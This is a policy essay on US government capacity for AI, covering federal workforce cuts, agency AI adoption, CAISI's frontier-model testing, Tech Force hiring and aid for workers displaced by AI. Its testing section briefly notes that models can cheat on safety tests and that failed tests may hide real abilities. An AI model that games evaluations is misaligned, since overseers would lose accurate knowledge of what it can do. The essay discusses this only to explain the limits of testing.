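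An AI assistant might get an applicant through 212 questions faster, but the state would do better to delete most of them. Lewis (2026) argued more generally in *AI in government* that AI may amplify an agency's existing inefficiencies unless the agency also changes how it works. Pahlka was more hopeful in ChinaTalk's *Jen Pahlka*, which discussed New Jersey's 7,119 pages of rules on unemployment insurance. She thought AI could help officials simplify such rules but couldn't supply the political will, because nearly every bad rule benefits somebody who will defend it.

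A president could use easier firing to replace experts with loyalists. Pahlka wanted to keep a civil service that could tell an administration what the science showed, and she feared that every new president would soon replace the whole workforce. Klein opposed indiscriminate firing, but the powers he wanted to give good managers would also go to bad ones. AGI would make the consequences more serious. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argued in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* that AGI could give a state oppressive powers of surveillance and control, or could leave it so weak beside private groups with AGI that people stopped regarding it as legitimate. More state capacity protects against that weakness but, without legal limits, increases the danger of oppression.

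### Cowen's case for cutting first

Cowen thought that much of the government, though by no means all of it, could eventually run with far fewer people. The image-generation company Midjourney had eight employees at its most innovative, and Sam Altman was predicting billion-dollar companies with one employee. In those parts of government, Cowen imagined roughly the same people at the top giving orders to AI systems, with only a small staff below them.

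That alone doesn't show that the cuts should come before the AI, and for this Cowen relied on history. The political scientist Steven Teles uses the word "kludgeocracy" for a government made of clumsy fixes piled on top of one another, and Cowen thought Washington had been accumulating them for at least 50 years. Everybody in government knew about the problem, and Al Gore's attempt to fix it in the 1990s did some good, but the kludges kept accumulating. Cowen concluded that orderly reform had failed and that the choice left was between more of the same and a painful disruption, which AI and later administrations would sort out over eight to twelve years. He compared this with the New Deal, when new agencies began without experience, data or proper staff and gradually improved.

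Pahlka had some sympathy for this. She told Cowen about a senior Air Force official who said the defense budget needed a 50 percent cut, because cuts of 15 or 20 percent had never been enough of a shock to change how anyone behaved. But she was sad that nobody had seriously tried to cause such a shock in a responsible way.

Cowen's most specific proposal concerned the US Agency for International Development (USAID). He asked Klein to imagine it in five years with about 350 employees plus AGI, far fewer American contractors and possibly more money to give away. Klein could imagine supporting that, but he pointed out that AGI would mostly be choosing the best programs, as the charity evaluator GiveWell already does, and that somebody would still have to put vaccines into people's arms. He thought that AGI was doing very little in the example, and that the agency would improve through a clear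 idea of what aid was for and the determination to override the bureaucracy, both of which a president could have supplied in 2025. Klein also thought the administration and its critics really disagreed about whether to give aid at all, and that talk of efficiency concealed this.

Klein wanted "to see the thing we are doing the firings for working first". He doubted that Altman's tiny companies would be a useful model for the Social Security Administration in 2027. He also worried that an agency that guards against rare disasters could lose its staff and look fine for years, until something went wrong. The administration had already fired nuclear safety workers without realizing what they did, and then had to look for them to ask them back.

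Klein conceded that DOGE had shown many supposed rules were only habits. Designers of social programs, for example, had long believed they couldn't get certain Treasury data, and DOGE got it. Klein thought liberals should be ashamed that they had given up on reforming government and left the job to Musk. He hoped the next administration would keep DOGE's lesson without repeating its destruction.

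Both plans depend on being able to reverse a decision later. Cowen's does little harm if a future government can rehire the people it turns out to need, but a great deal if they won't come back. Klein's plan is to wait, which does little harm if managers can reduce staff once the AI works. Under the existing rules they might never be able to, so his plan needs his civil service reforms to pass, and Cowen had good grounds for doubting that they would.

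### What the cuts removed

The administration followed an order much closer to Cowen's. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, collected figures from 22 large agencies. Its *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) reports that nearly 378,000 employees left these agencies during 2025 and about 127,000 joined. Their total workforce fell by nearly 256,000, or more than 11 percent. The Department of Education lost over 45 percent of its staff and the Department of Homeland Security about 1 percent. USAID did not provide data.

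The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human-resources agency, published a lower figure in December 2025. It expected about 317,000 departures for the year, about 24,000 of them involuntary, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Workforce’s Toll After a Year of DOGE and Trump* (2025). Many of those who left voluntarily had accepted "deferred resignation", an offer to quit and keep being paid for several months.

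A voluntary program lets employees decide who leaves, and those with the best prospects elsewhere may be the most eager to go. OPM replied in *Last Year's Workforce Reductions Were Real* that agency heads could exempt any job they considered critical and often did. But in early 2025 they were protecting the jobs that mattered then. Klein's method would have required judging which jobs AI would make more important, and it's hard to see how anyone could have done that for the whole government in a few weeks.

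The Partnership for Public Service's *The Federal Workforce One Year into the Trump Administration* reports that USAID was 94.6 percent smaller in January 2026 than in September 2024. Its staff was then as small as Cowen had proposed, but it had no AGI to help with the work. The IRS had lost almost a quarter of its workforce. USAID and the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, together accounted for 77.9 percent of formal layoffs. That figure covers the whole health department and doesn't show how many drug reviewers left, but a government that expected many new medicines would probably not have started its cuts in the department that reviews them.

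The administration also broke up the small technology teams that most resembled what Klein and Pahlka wanted. Trump renamed the US Digital Service the US DOGE Service on his first day in office. Goldman (2025) reported in *Elon Musk overhauled the Obama-era Digital Services agency and turned it into DOGE* that DOGE dismissed about a third of the staff by anonymous email on Valentine's Day. Another 21 resigned later that month, saying they would not use their skills to dismantle public services.

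Around the beginning of March the General Services Administration closed 18F, a team of technologists who helped other agencies build and buy software. Federal News Network's *After rocky history, GSA shuts down 18F office* (2025) reported that this affected about 85 people. An official told them that the office was "non-critical". 18F had helped build Direct File, which by then was available in 25 states, and had completed 455 projects in its first ten years. But early on it cost more than it earned and broke federal rules, and in 2023 an inspector general found that it had misled agencies about the security of Login.gov, a system for signing in to government websites. These were reasons to supervise 18F better, and Federal News Network noted that the office had since regained some of its customers' trust.

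The two teams were tiny, so their loss barely shows in the totals, but they mattered more than their size suggests because they knew how to change an agency's software from inside. Klein credited both with improving on the purchasing system that had produced the failed launch of healthcare.gov. Cutting them was also the clearest example of what Pahlka had warned about, because it removed go energy and left most of the stop energy in place.

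### Rebuilding in 2026

Cowen expected a later administration to rehire whoever was needed, but Trump's own officials started doing so within about a year. Newhouse (2026), in *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook*, reported in June that OPM was promoting job websites for students, technology recruitment programs and job postings shared across agencies, all of which the Biden administration had also used. In August OPM set a goal for early-career workers to make up at least a third of outside hires (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center of staffing*). The same month it urged agencies to use AI to speed up hiring (Robles, 2026, *OPM memo pushes agencies to speed up hiring with AI*).

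There was dispute over how much of the 2025 staff reduction agencies had already reversed. *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs* (Newhouse, 2026) covered a Partnership for Public Service analysis that matched people who had taken the deferred resignation offer with new employees in the same unit and type of job. The analysis found 20,557 matches by June 2026. MeriTalk reported that agencies had often hired while people in similar jobs were probably still on paid leave. OPM answered that nearly 140,000 people had taken the offer, so more than 85 percent had no replacement even by the Partnership's method, which OPM thought overstated the number of replacements.

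OPM was right that most of the reduction had lasted, but the Partnership's figures cast doubt on the claim that agencies had carefully chosen which jobs to give up. About one departure in seven was apparently from a type of job they still needed to fill. The new hires were on average 1.4 pay grades below the people who left. OPM presented this as a benefit because the workforce was old and needed new talent, and Klein had also wanted hiring to be easier. But the 2025 dismissals had fallen heavily on recent hires. The share of federal employees under 30 dropped from 8.9 percent in September 2024 to 7.9 percent in January 2026, compared with 19.4 percent in the whole US labor force.

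By November 2026 it was also unclear how many young people would join the government. In *OPM's federal hiring push runs up against young workers' waning interest*, Newhouse (2026) reported that the head of OPM and the transportation secretary visited Texas Christian University and urged students to consider federal careers despite the cuts. Cowen's plan could still succeed, since he allowed up to 12 years for it, but students' waning interest means that a government that fires people quickly shouldn't assume it can replace them as quickly.

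### How agencies were using AI

Federal agencies have to publish lists of the ways they use AI. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 3,611 uses, up 105 percent in a year. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted the previous year differently and got an increase of 69 percent. Growth began before Trump returned to office. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) found that the number of uses at 11 agencies nearly doubled between 2023 and 2024.

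These lists are a poor measure of what agencies can do. Only some offices counted ordinary statistical software as AI. A single agency can also distort the total. NASA reported 425 uses, an increase of roughly 2,260 percent according to FedScoop. The Defense Department doesn't have to report. The lists also leave out whatever DOGE did with AI, so readers can't tell from them whether DOGE's systems were replacing the people who had left.

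Brookings found that nearly 60 percent of the uses with a known status were pilots or at an earlier stage. Contractors had helped build 72 percent of the fully deployed systems for which agencies gave details, while agencies built a larger share of the early projects themselves. Agencies may have been becoming more capable, or they may have been able to build prototypes but needed companies to make them work on a large scale. Pahlka's worry about agencies that can't run their own software fits the second explanation.

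Agencies must describe how they test and monitor riskier AI systems, meaning any that are the main basis for an important decision, such as whether somebody receives a benefit. More than 85 percent of the deployed systems in this category lacked some of the required information. Agencies may have done the tests without reporting them, but nobody outside can tell.

Employees had changed faster than their agencies. Klein had criticized Biden's staff for not using Claude to write memos. Semafor, citing a Gallup survey that included state employees, reported that by the last quarter of 2025, 43 percent of public-sector workers used AI at least a few times a year and 21 percent used it frequently, close to the rates in private companies. Smart Cities Dive reported that only 37 percent of public-sector workers said their organization had a clear AI strategy.

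Old procedures still slowed any substantial agency work. Agencies begin preparing a budget a year and a half before the fiscal year starts, so they have to guess what AI will be able to do by then and what it will cost. If an agency wants to survey the public about a new tool, the Paperwork Reduction Act can delay the survey by six to nine months, and dismissing employees doesn't remove this delay or the one in budgeting.

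Almost all of this evidence concerns AI that agencies use themselves. Klein was at least as interested in what happens when people outside government use AI to send agencies more drug applications, permit requests or fraud complaints, and the lists of AI uses don't measure that. Cutting jobs first may have slowed the use of AI inside government. Brookings suggested that DOGE had linked AI so openly to job losses that federal employees might be more reluctant to adopt tools that could save them time.

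## Putting AI expertise inside government

A federal agency can use chatbots without employing anyone who knows what the next model will be able to do. Its officials then have to ask the company building the model, which has reasons to exaggerate the model's power to investors and its safety to regulators. Klein was already wishing for 300 AI experts in government in 2023. With enough experts, the government could examine models itself and notice when a company was mistaken or misleading.

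Some specialists wanted AI experts to do more than advise the government. In his talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (Beall, 2025), the former Pentagon official Mark Beall told technologists that the government needed them "in positions of authority". He partly blamed Washington's ignorance on AI researchers, many of whom had once avoided officials for fear that discussing AGI with them would speed up a dangerous race.

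The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) describes a September 2025 meeting in the US Capitol of about 80 people from government, industry, universities and national security institutions. Panelists thought the government lacked the capacity to respond to more autonomous AI and was mostly preparing for the systems it already had. The federation's policy options included independent government testing, a trusted way for frontier labs to share information, and an office to coordinate work on AI risk, modeled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center. The Future of Life Institute, which co-hosted the meeting, campaigns on AI risk, so the guests were probably more worried than people in Washington generally.

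### Informing Congress

In their May 28 column for Axios, VandeHei and Allen called most members of Congress "woefully uninformed" about AI and its effect on their constituents. They suggested a joint committee on AI or more formal briefings for all lawmakers, an idea they drew from conversations with Anthropic and others. They hoped that better-informed officials would inform the public. But they gave the proposal a single sentence and did not explain who would sit on the committee, what powers it would have or who would give the briefings.

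Briefings are quick to arrange and need no new law, but a member of Congress who hears about a model only from the company that built it can't check the company's account. Government testers could give a more independent briefing if they were free to tell members what they found.

A joint committee, with members from the House and the Senate, could hire staff who would learn the subject over several years. Joint committees usually study a subject instead of writing bills, so the members would still have to persuade other committees to act. The version Marsh proposed could also subpoena the heads of the labs, so the labs could not decline to answer.

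Congress gets much of its technical information from the executive branch, and in 2026 it may have lost some of that information. On June 26 Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that the government's AI testers had been ordered to stop publishing their findings. If the reports cited in Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) were right, members who wanted to know what the newest models could do would need closed briefings or have to go back to asking the companies.

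### How a government testing body works

The testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Companies that have agreements with CAISI give it access to their models, often before public release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers frequently supply a version with reduced safeguards or none. Safeguards include the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. If testers used only the finished product, the model might refuse to help with a cyberattack, and they wouldn't learn whether it was able to. Someone who got around the safeguards would then discover an ability the government had missed.

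The testers next give the model tasks that stand in for a dangerous ability, such as finding a flaw in software and writing a program to exploit it. They can compare its results with those of earlier models or human experts. Specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. Some tests can take place in classified settings, and secrecy is sometimes unavoidable because a realistic test of whether a model could help design a weapon may contain information about how to design one.

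NIST describes the benefits as a clearer understanding within government and "voluntary product improvements". A company that receives a bad result can strengthen its safeguards, limit who may use the model or delay the release. CAISI cannot order any of these steps, and it cannot demand access to a model. A bad result therefore changes a release only if the company chooses to act on it or another part of the government steps in.

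CAISI had no power to compel companies, but other parts of the government have stronger powers over them. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models, and the company took them offline entirely. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the White House had first threatened controls after learning that an organization abroad had access to Anthropic's Mythos model. The White House said the organization had direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. Because testing and legal power sat in different offices, the two might be looking at different evidence.

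### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration founded CAISI in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It began with a budget of $10 million and no regulatory authority, according to the EA Crux Project's wiki page *US AI Safety Institute* (2025). MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* dates the institute's first research and testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, to August 2024.

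Klein's description of the Biden-era arrangements as voluntary fits these agreements but not Biden's executive order, which instructed companies to test new models for safety and share the results with the government before release. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* notes that Trump effectively ended that requirement when he revoked the order. The voluntary agreements stayed in place.

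Some people who supported Trump's general approach to AI thought he should keep the institute and add to it. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that wanted DOGE to drive the use of AI in government, submitted a comment in 2025 on the administration's planned AI strategy. It recommended that the institute continue its voluntary tests and extend them to foreign models such as DeepSeek's. It also proposed a 24-hour AI Operations Center to follow developments at the frontier labs, using the Defense Production Act to obtain current information from them.

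The foundation wanted to bring back a form of Biden's disclosure rule too. Biden's rule covered models based on how much computation went into training them, while the foundation's version would have covered only models that significantly advanced the state of the art on tests of dangerous abilities. If the tests are good, they are a better guide to danger, since how dangerous a model is doesn't depend only on how much computation went into training it. But someone has to run the tests before anyone knows whether the rule applies, so the foundation's version depends more on expert staff.

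Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025, complaining of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". CAISI kept testing models and also took on a more commercial role. In March, NIST (2026) presented slides that listed CAISI's focus areas as encouraging the use of AI across the economy, supporting the adoption of American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, helping companies deploy AI securely and protecting American AI from adversaries. According to its NIST web page, CAISI is also supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. These duties may help CAISI get along better with the companies, but they also give it some reason to hesitate before publishing bad news about an American model.

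Its budget remained small. Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire* puts it at $10 million for fiscal 2026, unchanged from the previous two years. The think tank IFP puts the operating budget at $15 million and considers that too little for the work the administration had assigned. Even $15 million would pay only 75 people at $200,000 each, with nothing left for benefits, computers or secure offices.

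Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science and technology office, told a House hearing in January 2026 that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop reported. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who sponsors a bill to establish the center in law, thought it probably needed close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. In June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of a broader AI bill that would authorize the center's funding for three years. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) pointed out that the bill's limits on state AI laws faced sustained opposition and could stall it. Even if the bill passed, Congress would have to pass a separate spending bill to provide the authorized money.

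### The 2026 agreements and the new cyber tests

Officials became much more interested in testing in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos was so good at finding ways to break into software that the government considered it a national security risk. On May 5 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for early access to their models. It had already renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect Trump's priorities. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

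VandeHei and Allen asked in June 2025 for a way to detect dangerous capabilities before release, and these agreements provided much of this. Platformer, whose author disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, described the policy as a return to an idea that Trump's own officials had mocked. It also reported the fear that an administration with the power to approve models might refuse those it considered "woke", or demand favors in return for approval. CAISI's lack of legal power reduces that danger, but it also means CAISI can do less about a model that really is unsafe.

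Within a month Trump gave much of the cybersecurity work to other agencies. His executive order of June 2 created a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it. The order asks participating companies to give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", which are meant to include companies that run critical infrastructure. The order sets no public criteria for choosing the partners.

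These tests were also voluntary. The administration settled their details at the start of August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the official did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results. The White House had still not published the testing framework by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

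CAISI had trouble keeping a director. The administration first chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, and pushed him out in April after four days, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cites a Washington Post report that the White House had only then realized he had worked for Anthropic, a company it was in a dispute with. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) differs slightly, reporting that Burns was still going through the hiring process when the department picked someone else.

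That person was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after about three months and joined the think tank CSIS (2026) in October. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head of CAISI while still running the rest of NIST. When the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, it did not name CAISI among the agencies involved.

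### Who ran AI policy in mid-2026

Nobody was clearly in charge of AI policy at the White House by then. David Sacks had stepped down as AI and crypto czar in March, and PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* reported in July that he still had no successor. Sriram Krishnan, the other main architect of Trump's AI policy, planned to leave at the end of June.

Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* describes how influence passed to a broader group. Lutnick had signed the letter that imposed export controls on Anthropic, and represented the administration in AI talks alongside the G7 summit. Banks and infrastructure companies trusted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, helped reopen communication with Anthropic, while Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council continued Sacks and Krishnan's agenda, including their effort to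 override state AI laws. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had been too slow. Cairncross's head of policy, Thomas Lind, was also about to leave, which would leave the administration with even less technical knowledge.

As a result, people whose experience was mostly in finance, trade and politics made more of the decisions. Amazon took its concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models to Bessent, who did not directly oversee AI testing. A company should be able to warn a cabinet secretary, but a secretary without technical staff would find it hard to tell whether the warning was sound, or how much it reflected the company's own interests. CAISI had people who could have checked, though its director was in technical meetings while Lutnick was at the summit. Beall wanted to avoid roughly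 this situation by putting technologists in positions of authority.

### The US Tech Force

The government's largest new hiring effort, the US Tech Force, sought technologists in general, not only AI specialists. The Office of Personnel Management announced it in December 2025 and wanted to hire 1,000 people by the end of March 2026, mostly for salaries of about $130,000 to $195,000, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025). Recruits would serve for two years. About 40 companies, including Nvidia and Amazon Web Services, would train them and lend managers to the government.

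Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026) reported in May that Tech Force had made 180 to 200 hires, but only ten had started work. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reported that the number at work rose to about 60 in June and about 500 in November, half the target of 1,000 and nearly eight months late. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said the program was "going really well", and his agency still expected to reach 1,000.

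Part of the delay arose because OPM tested and screened applicants, then sent agencies a central list, which their personnel offices weren't used to hiring from. LawAI's *US Tech Force* compares two earlier programs. The Presidential Management Fellows program also left the final choice to agencies after central screening. In the smaller US Digital Corps, the General Services Administration employed the fellows and sent them on assignment, so agencies didn't have to hire their own. Officials gave other reasons for the slow start. Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, complained of lengthy onboarding. Pete Waterman, who directs the government's approval program for cloud services, said that preference for veterans had made hiring harder, a public comment that led to his temporary suspension.

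Even if the Tech Force reaches 1,000 people, it will replace only about one in twenty of the almost 20,000 technology workers the government lost in 2025. It also recruits mainly software, data and cybersecurity workers near the start of their careers. The first to join OPM had graduated from college the year before, and Kupor planned to have others look for fraud in federal employees' health insurance. These recruits could help agencies run their own software, as Pahlka wanted, but the program wasn't designed to find people who could examine an unreleased frontier model.

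More specialized hiring was also under way. OPM and NASA started a version for the space agency in March, and the Pentagon followed with its own in June (Graham 2026, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*). CAISI also sought AI experts, offering federal jobs and guest research positions in NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*.

### Pay, capture and false reassurance

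The government can't match the salaries at frontier labs. The Tech Force pays far more than the Digital Corps, whose fellows in Washington start at $86,000, but even $200,000 is modest for an experienced AI researcher. Higher pay can also cause resentment. One person familiar with the program told Nextgov/FCW that applicants for its senior-grade jobs lacked the usual experience for that grade, and wondered how their future colleagues would react.

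CAISI can offer some things a lab can't, including access to unreleased models from five competing companies. Burns had worked at two frontier labs and was willing to run CAISI, but the White House removed him, so money was not what kept him out of government. Raising salaries would do little to attract people like him if they expected the same treatment.

His removal did not follow from a consistently applied rule against industry capture, in which officials come to serve the companies they are supposed to oversee. In March 2026 the Justice Department approved OPM's plan to let managers on loan to the Tech Force keep their deferred pay from their companies, an arrangement that worried ethics experts. A manager who expects a large payment from an AI company has a reason to avoid harming it. The government could reduce the conflict by keeping such people away from decisions about their employers.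 A ban on everyone who has worked at a frontier lab would exclude many of the people who know most about frontier models.

Tests can also make a model look safer than it is. A model that fails a dangerous task may still be able to do it, because the testers may have asked in the wrong way or stopped too early. If 100 independent attempts to get a model to break into a system all fail, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. At that rate, an attacker who made 10,000 attempts would succeed about 300 times. The model may also improve once users give it better tools. Models can cheat on the tests too, a problem that CAISI's research blog has discussed. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argued in September that frontier AI was exposing the limits of existing testing systems.

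Secrecy makes such mistakes harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists objected that no outside experts could catch errors in the NSA's assessments. It proposed that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check them. These centers already have secure buildings and technical staff, and because their outside work is limited, they don't depend on the developers for money. The checks would take time and money, and the agencies would still make the final decision.

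## Plans for workers who lose jobs to AI

Better agencies and more experts would do little directly for workers whose employers replace them with cheaper software. VandeHei and Allen's May 28, 2025 column for Axios has the fullest labor agenda of all the columns. Much of it came from their interview with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic.

Amodei forecast that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He expected this to differ from an ordinary recession. In one scenario he described, doctors can cure cancer, the economy grows 10% a year and the budget balances, but a fifth of people have no job. The country could then afford to help the unemployed, and the hard part would be getting the money from those who had it to those who needed it.

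VandeHei and Allen also described how employers might replace workers with AI in stages. Companies would stop creating new jobs, then stop replacing people who left, and finally replace existing staff with AI agents, which carry out whole tasks on their own. The first two steps involve no layoffs, so the first people to lose out would often be graduates looking for a first job. They might not qualify for unemployment benefits, which mostly go to people who have already had a job.

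### Warnings and better data

Amodei told VandeHei and Allen that "the first step is warn." He wanted the government and AI companies to explain plainly how work was going to change, so that people in vulnerable jobs could reconsider their careers. Anthropic had already set up a council of economic advisers and an Economic Index, which publishes data on how people in different occupations use Claude. Amodei hoped other companies would share similar data.

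The warning in VandeHei and Allen's column can be hard to act on. The column listed technology, finance, law and consulting among the threatened fields, so a student who gave up programming for law would have moved from one threatened field to another. They did not suggest where such people should go instead.

Usage data can show that accountants are giving Claude more of their work, but not whether their firms are taking on more clients or planning to hire fewer accountants. In its June 2026 economic policy framework, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that one company's data was incomplete. It asked for better government surveys, a small federal unit to track AI's effects on each sector, and rules requiring AI labs and other firms, including Anthropic, to report how they use AI and how it affects their workforces.

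In November 2025 Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. The bill would require major companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department, which would publish the results, according to Warner's office (*Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost*, 2025). MeriTalk adds that the reports would be quarterly and would also cover hiring, retraining, and jobs left unfilled because of AI. The unfilled jobs are important because VandeHei and Allen expected the damage to begin there.

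ESG Dive (2025) reported that Hawley supported the bill by citing a projection that AI would raise unemployment by as much as 20 percent in five years. This looks like the top of Amodei's range, though Amodei said only that it could happen.

In March 2026 the senators also asked for existing federal surveys to include questions about AI, including the monthly survey of households and the survey of job openings and layoffs (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). The reporting requirement was still a proposal in June, when three House members introduced their own version (Office of Congressman Steven Horsford, *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs*, 2026).

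The bill would rely on employers to say which job losses AI had caused, but they may not know or may prefer a particular answer. If a company buys an AI system, loses a large client and cuts 500 jobs, investors might be impressed if it blames AI and worried if it blames the lost client. The explanations employers give can also be unstable. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Employers blamed AI for 38,579 announced job cuts in May 2026, about 40 percent of that month's total, but for only 1,265 in October. A few large announcements could account for much of the difference, but AI did not become less capable over those five months.

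Another problem, Andy Challenger of the same firm pointed out, is that companies may be cutting jobs to free up money for AI, whether or not it can do the work. A company that only needed the money may have to hire again when it finds that the work still needs doing. The survey questions wouldn't settle whether AI replaced the workers or the company just needed the money, though employers have less reason to mislead when their answers are confidential.

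### Learning to work with AI

VandeHei and Allen's column also suggested slowing job losses by helping workers understand how AI could assist with their existing tasks. Chief executives would educate themselves and their staff. VandeHei and Allen attributed the idea only to their conversations with Anthropic and others working on the problem.

Whether this saves jobs depends on how much more work there is to do. If ten paralegals each learn to review 50 percent more documents, their firm needs only seven of them to handle the same number of documents, but it can keep all ten if cheaper review brings in 50 percent more business. Amodei later made a similar point about demand, Fortune reported in May 2026. He invoked the Jevons paradox, the observation that making something cheaper to use can increase the total amount people use, and said that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, everyone does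 the remaining 10 percent.

In 2025, however, Amodei expected this kind of help to work only for a short time. Anthropic's research then showed people using AI mainly to assist them, but he thought companies would shift toward having it do the whole job in "as little as a couple of years or less". By October, Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) reported that Claude's users had become more likely to hand over full tasks. So even by its supporters' account, this measure is mostly a stopgap.

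Later proposals would change employers' incentives. Revana Sharfuddin of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, argued that American tax law favors machines over people. A business can immediately deduct the full cost of an AI system, but faces many restrictions on deducting the cost of training. She proposed letting businesses deduct the cost of all job-related training immediately, and removing the $5,250 limit on tax-free help with employees' education.

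Anthropic's 2026 framework proposed multi-year tax credits for companies that adopted AI and moved their workers into substantially different roles. It acknowledged that such credits could prop up unproductive firms and attract fraud. Some credits would also go to companies that would have kept those workers anyway.

### Retraining

VandeHei and Allen mentioned retraining as one of several policies that Washington should begin debating. They did not say who should receive it, what it should teach or how much it would cost.

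Anthropic's October 2025 article collected more specific ideas from outside researchers, without endorsing the ideas. Abigail Ball and Oren Cass of American Compass, a conservative think tank, wanted the government to pay employers $10,000 a year for each formal trainee, using money it now spends on higher education. Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning outlined a program modeled on Trade Adjustment Assistance, which has supported workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. They suggested starting at about $700 million a year and adjusting the budget as AI displaced more or fewer people.

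In an interview reported in Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025), Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, warned of 10 million people losing their jobs to AI and having no good alternative. Divided among that many people, $700 million is $70 each. The Ball and Cass subsidy would cost $100 billion a year for 10 million trainees, if employers could find places for them all.

The evidence on retraining is mixed, and depends heavily on the kind of program. Anthropic's framework reviewed several evaluations that assigned applicants at random to receive a service or not, so that researchers could compare otherwise similar people:

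- Traditional government training, such as the programs in the National Job Training Partnership Act Study of the 1990s, has a mixed record.
- Shorter programs that train people for particular employers or industries did better. The framework cites WorkAdvance, whose participants had significant income gains.
- Career counseling and help with job searches, which a federal experiment tested under the Workforce Investment Act, raised earnings modestly.

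The framework describes these gains only as "modest" or "significant", and a significant gain for a low-paid worker may be tiny beside a consultant's lost salary. WorkAdvance was aimed at low-income people, not the group Amodei was warning about. It also worked by preparing people for jobs that employers were struggling to fill. If AI reduces demand for many kinds of office work at once, there may be fewer such jobs. A program that succeeds with a few hundred trainees may also fail when a hundred thousand people want the same openings. Anthropic itself wrote that if AI could replace human labor across most of the economy, there might be no realistic combination of retraining and job matching that would restore full employment.

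Wage insurance helps displaced workers who take a lower-paid job by covering part of the difference for a limited time, up to a cap. For example, a program that covered half the difference would pay $10,000 a year to someone who went from earning $80,000 to $60,000. An American study cited in the framework examined a program open only to workers aged 50 or over by comparing displaced people on either side of that age. It found that eligible workers went back to work sooner, and that the program paid for itself through lower unemployment benefits and higher income-tax receipts. Studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. Wage insurance does nothing for people who can't find any job, so it is better suited to a labor market in which AI lowers pay than to one in which a fifth of people are out of work.

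### Unemployment insurance and the people it misses

The May column does not mention unemployment insurance, although most people who lose a job would turn to it first. The states run it and usually pay benefits for up to 26 weeks to people who have worked enough recently. VandeHei and Allen also do not say who would qualify for any new form of help. These omissions are a serious gap in a plan for unemployment of up to 20 percent, because the government would need a way to pay millions of people before it agreed on anything more ambitious.

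Anthropic's framework suggested making extensions of unemployment benefits automatic and uniform across the states. A program dating from 1970 already extends benefits when a state's unemployment is high, but it can start late and unevenly, and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions as well. Anthropic reported that longer benefits in the Great Recession and the pandemic did little to discourage people from looking for work and helped families keep up essential spending. Other research found that families' spending falls sharply when benefits run out.

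Many states run the program on old computer systems, so changing the rules would not be enough. During the pandemic, some states took months to implement emergency extensions and made billions of dollars in improper payments. Upgrading these systems is the kind of work Pahlka wanted agencies to be able to do themselves, and they would need to finish it before a surge in claims.

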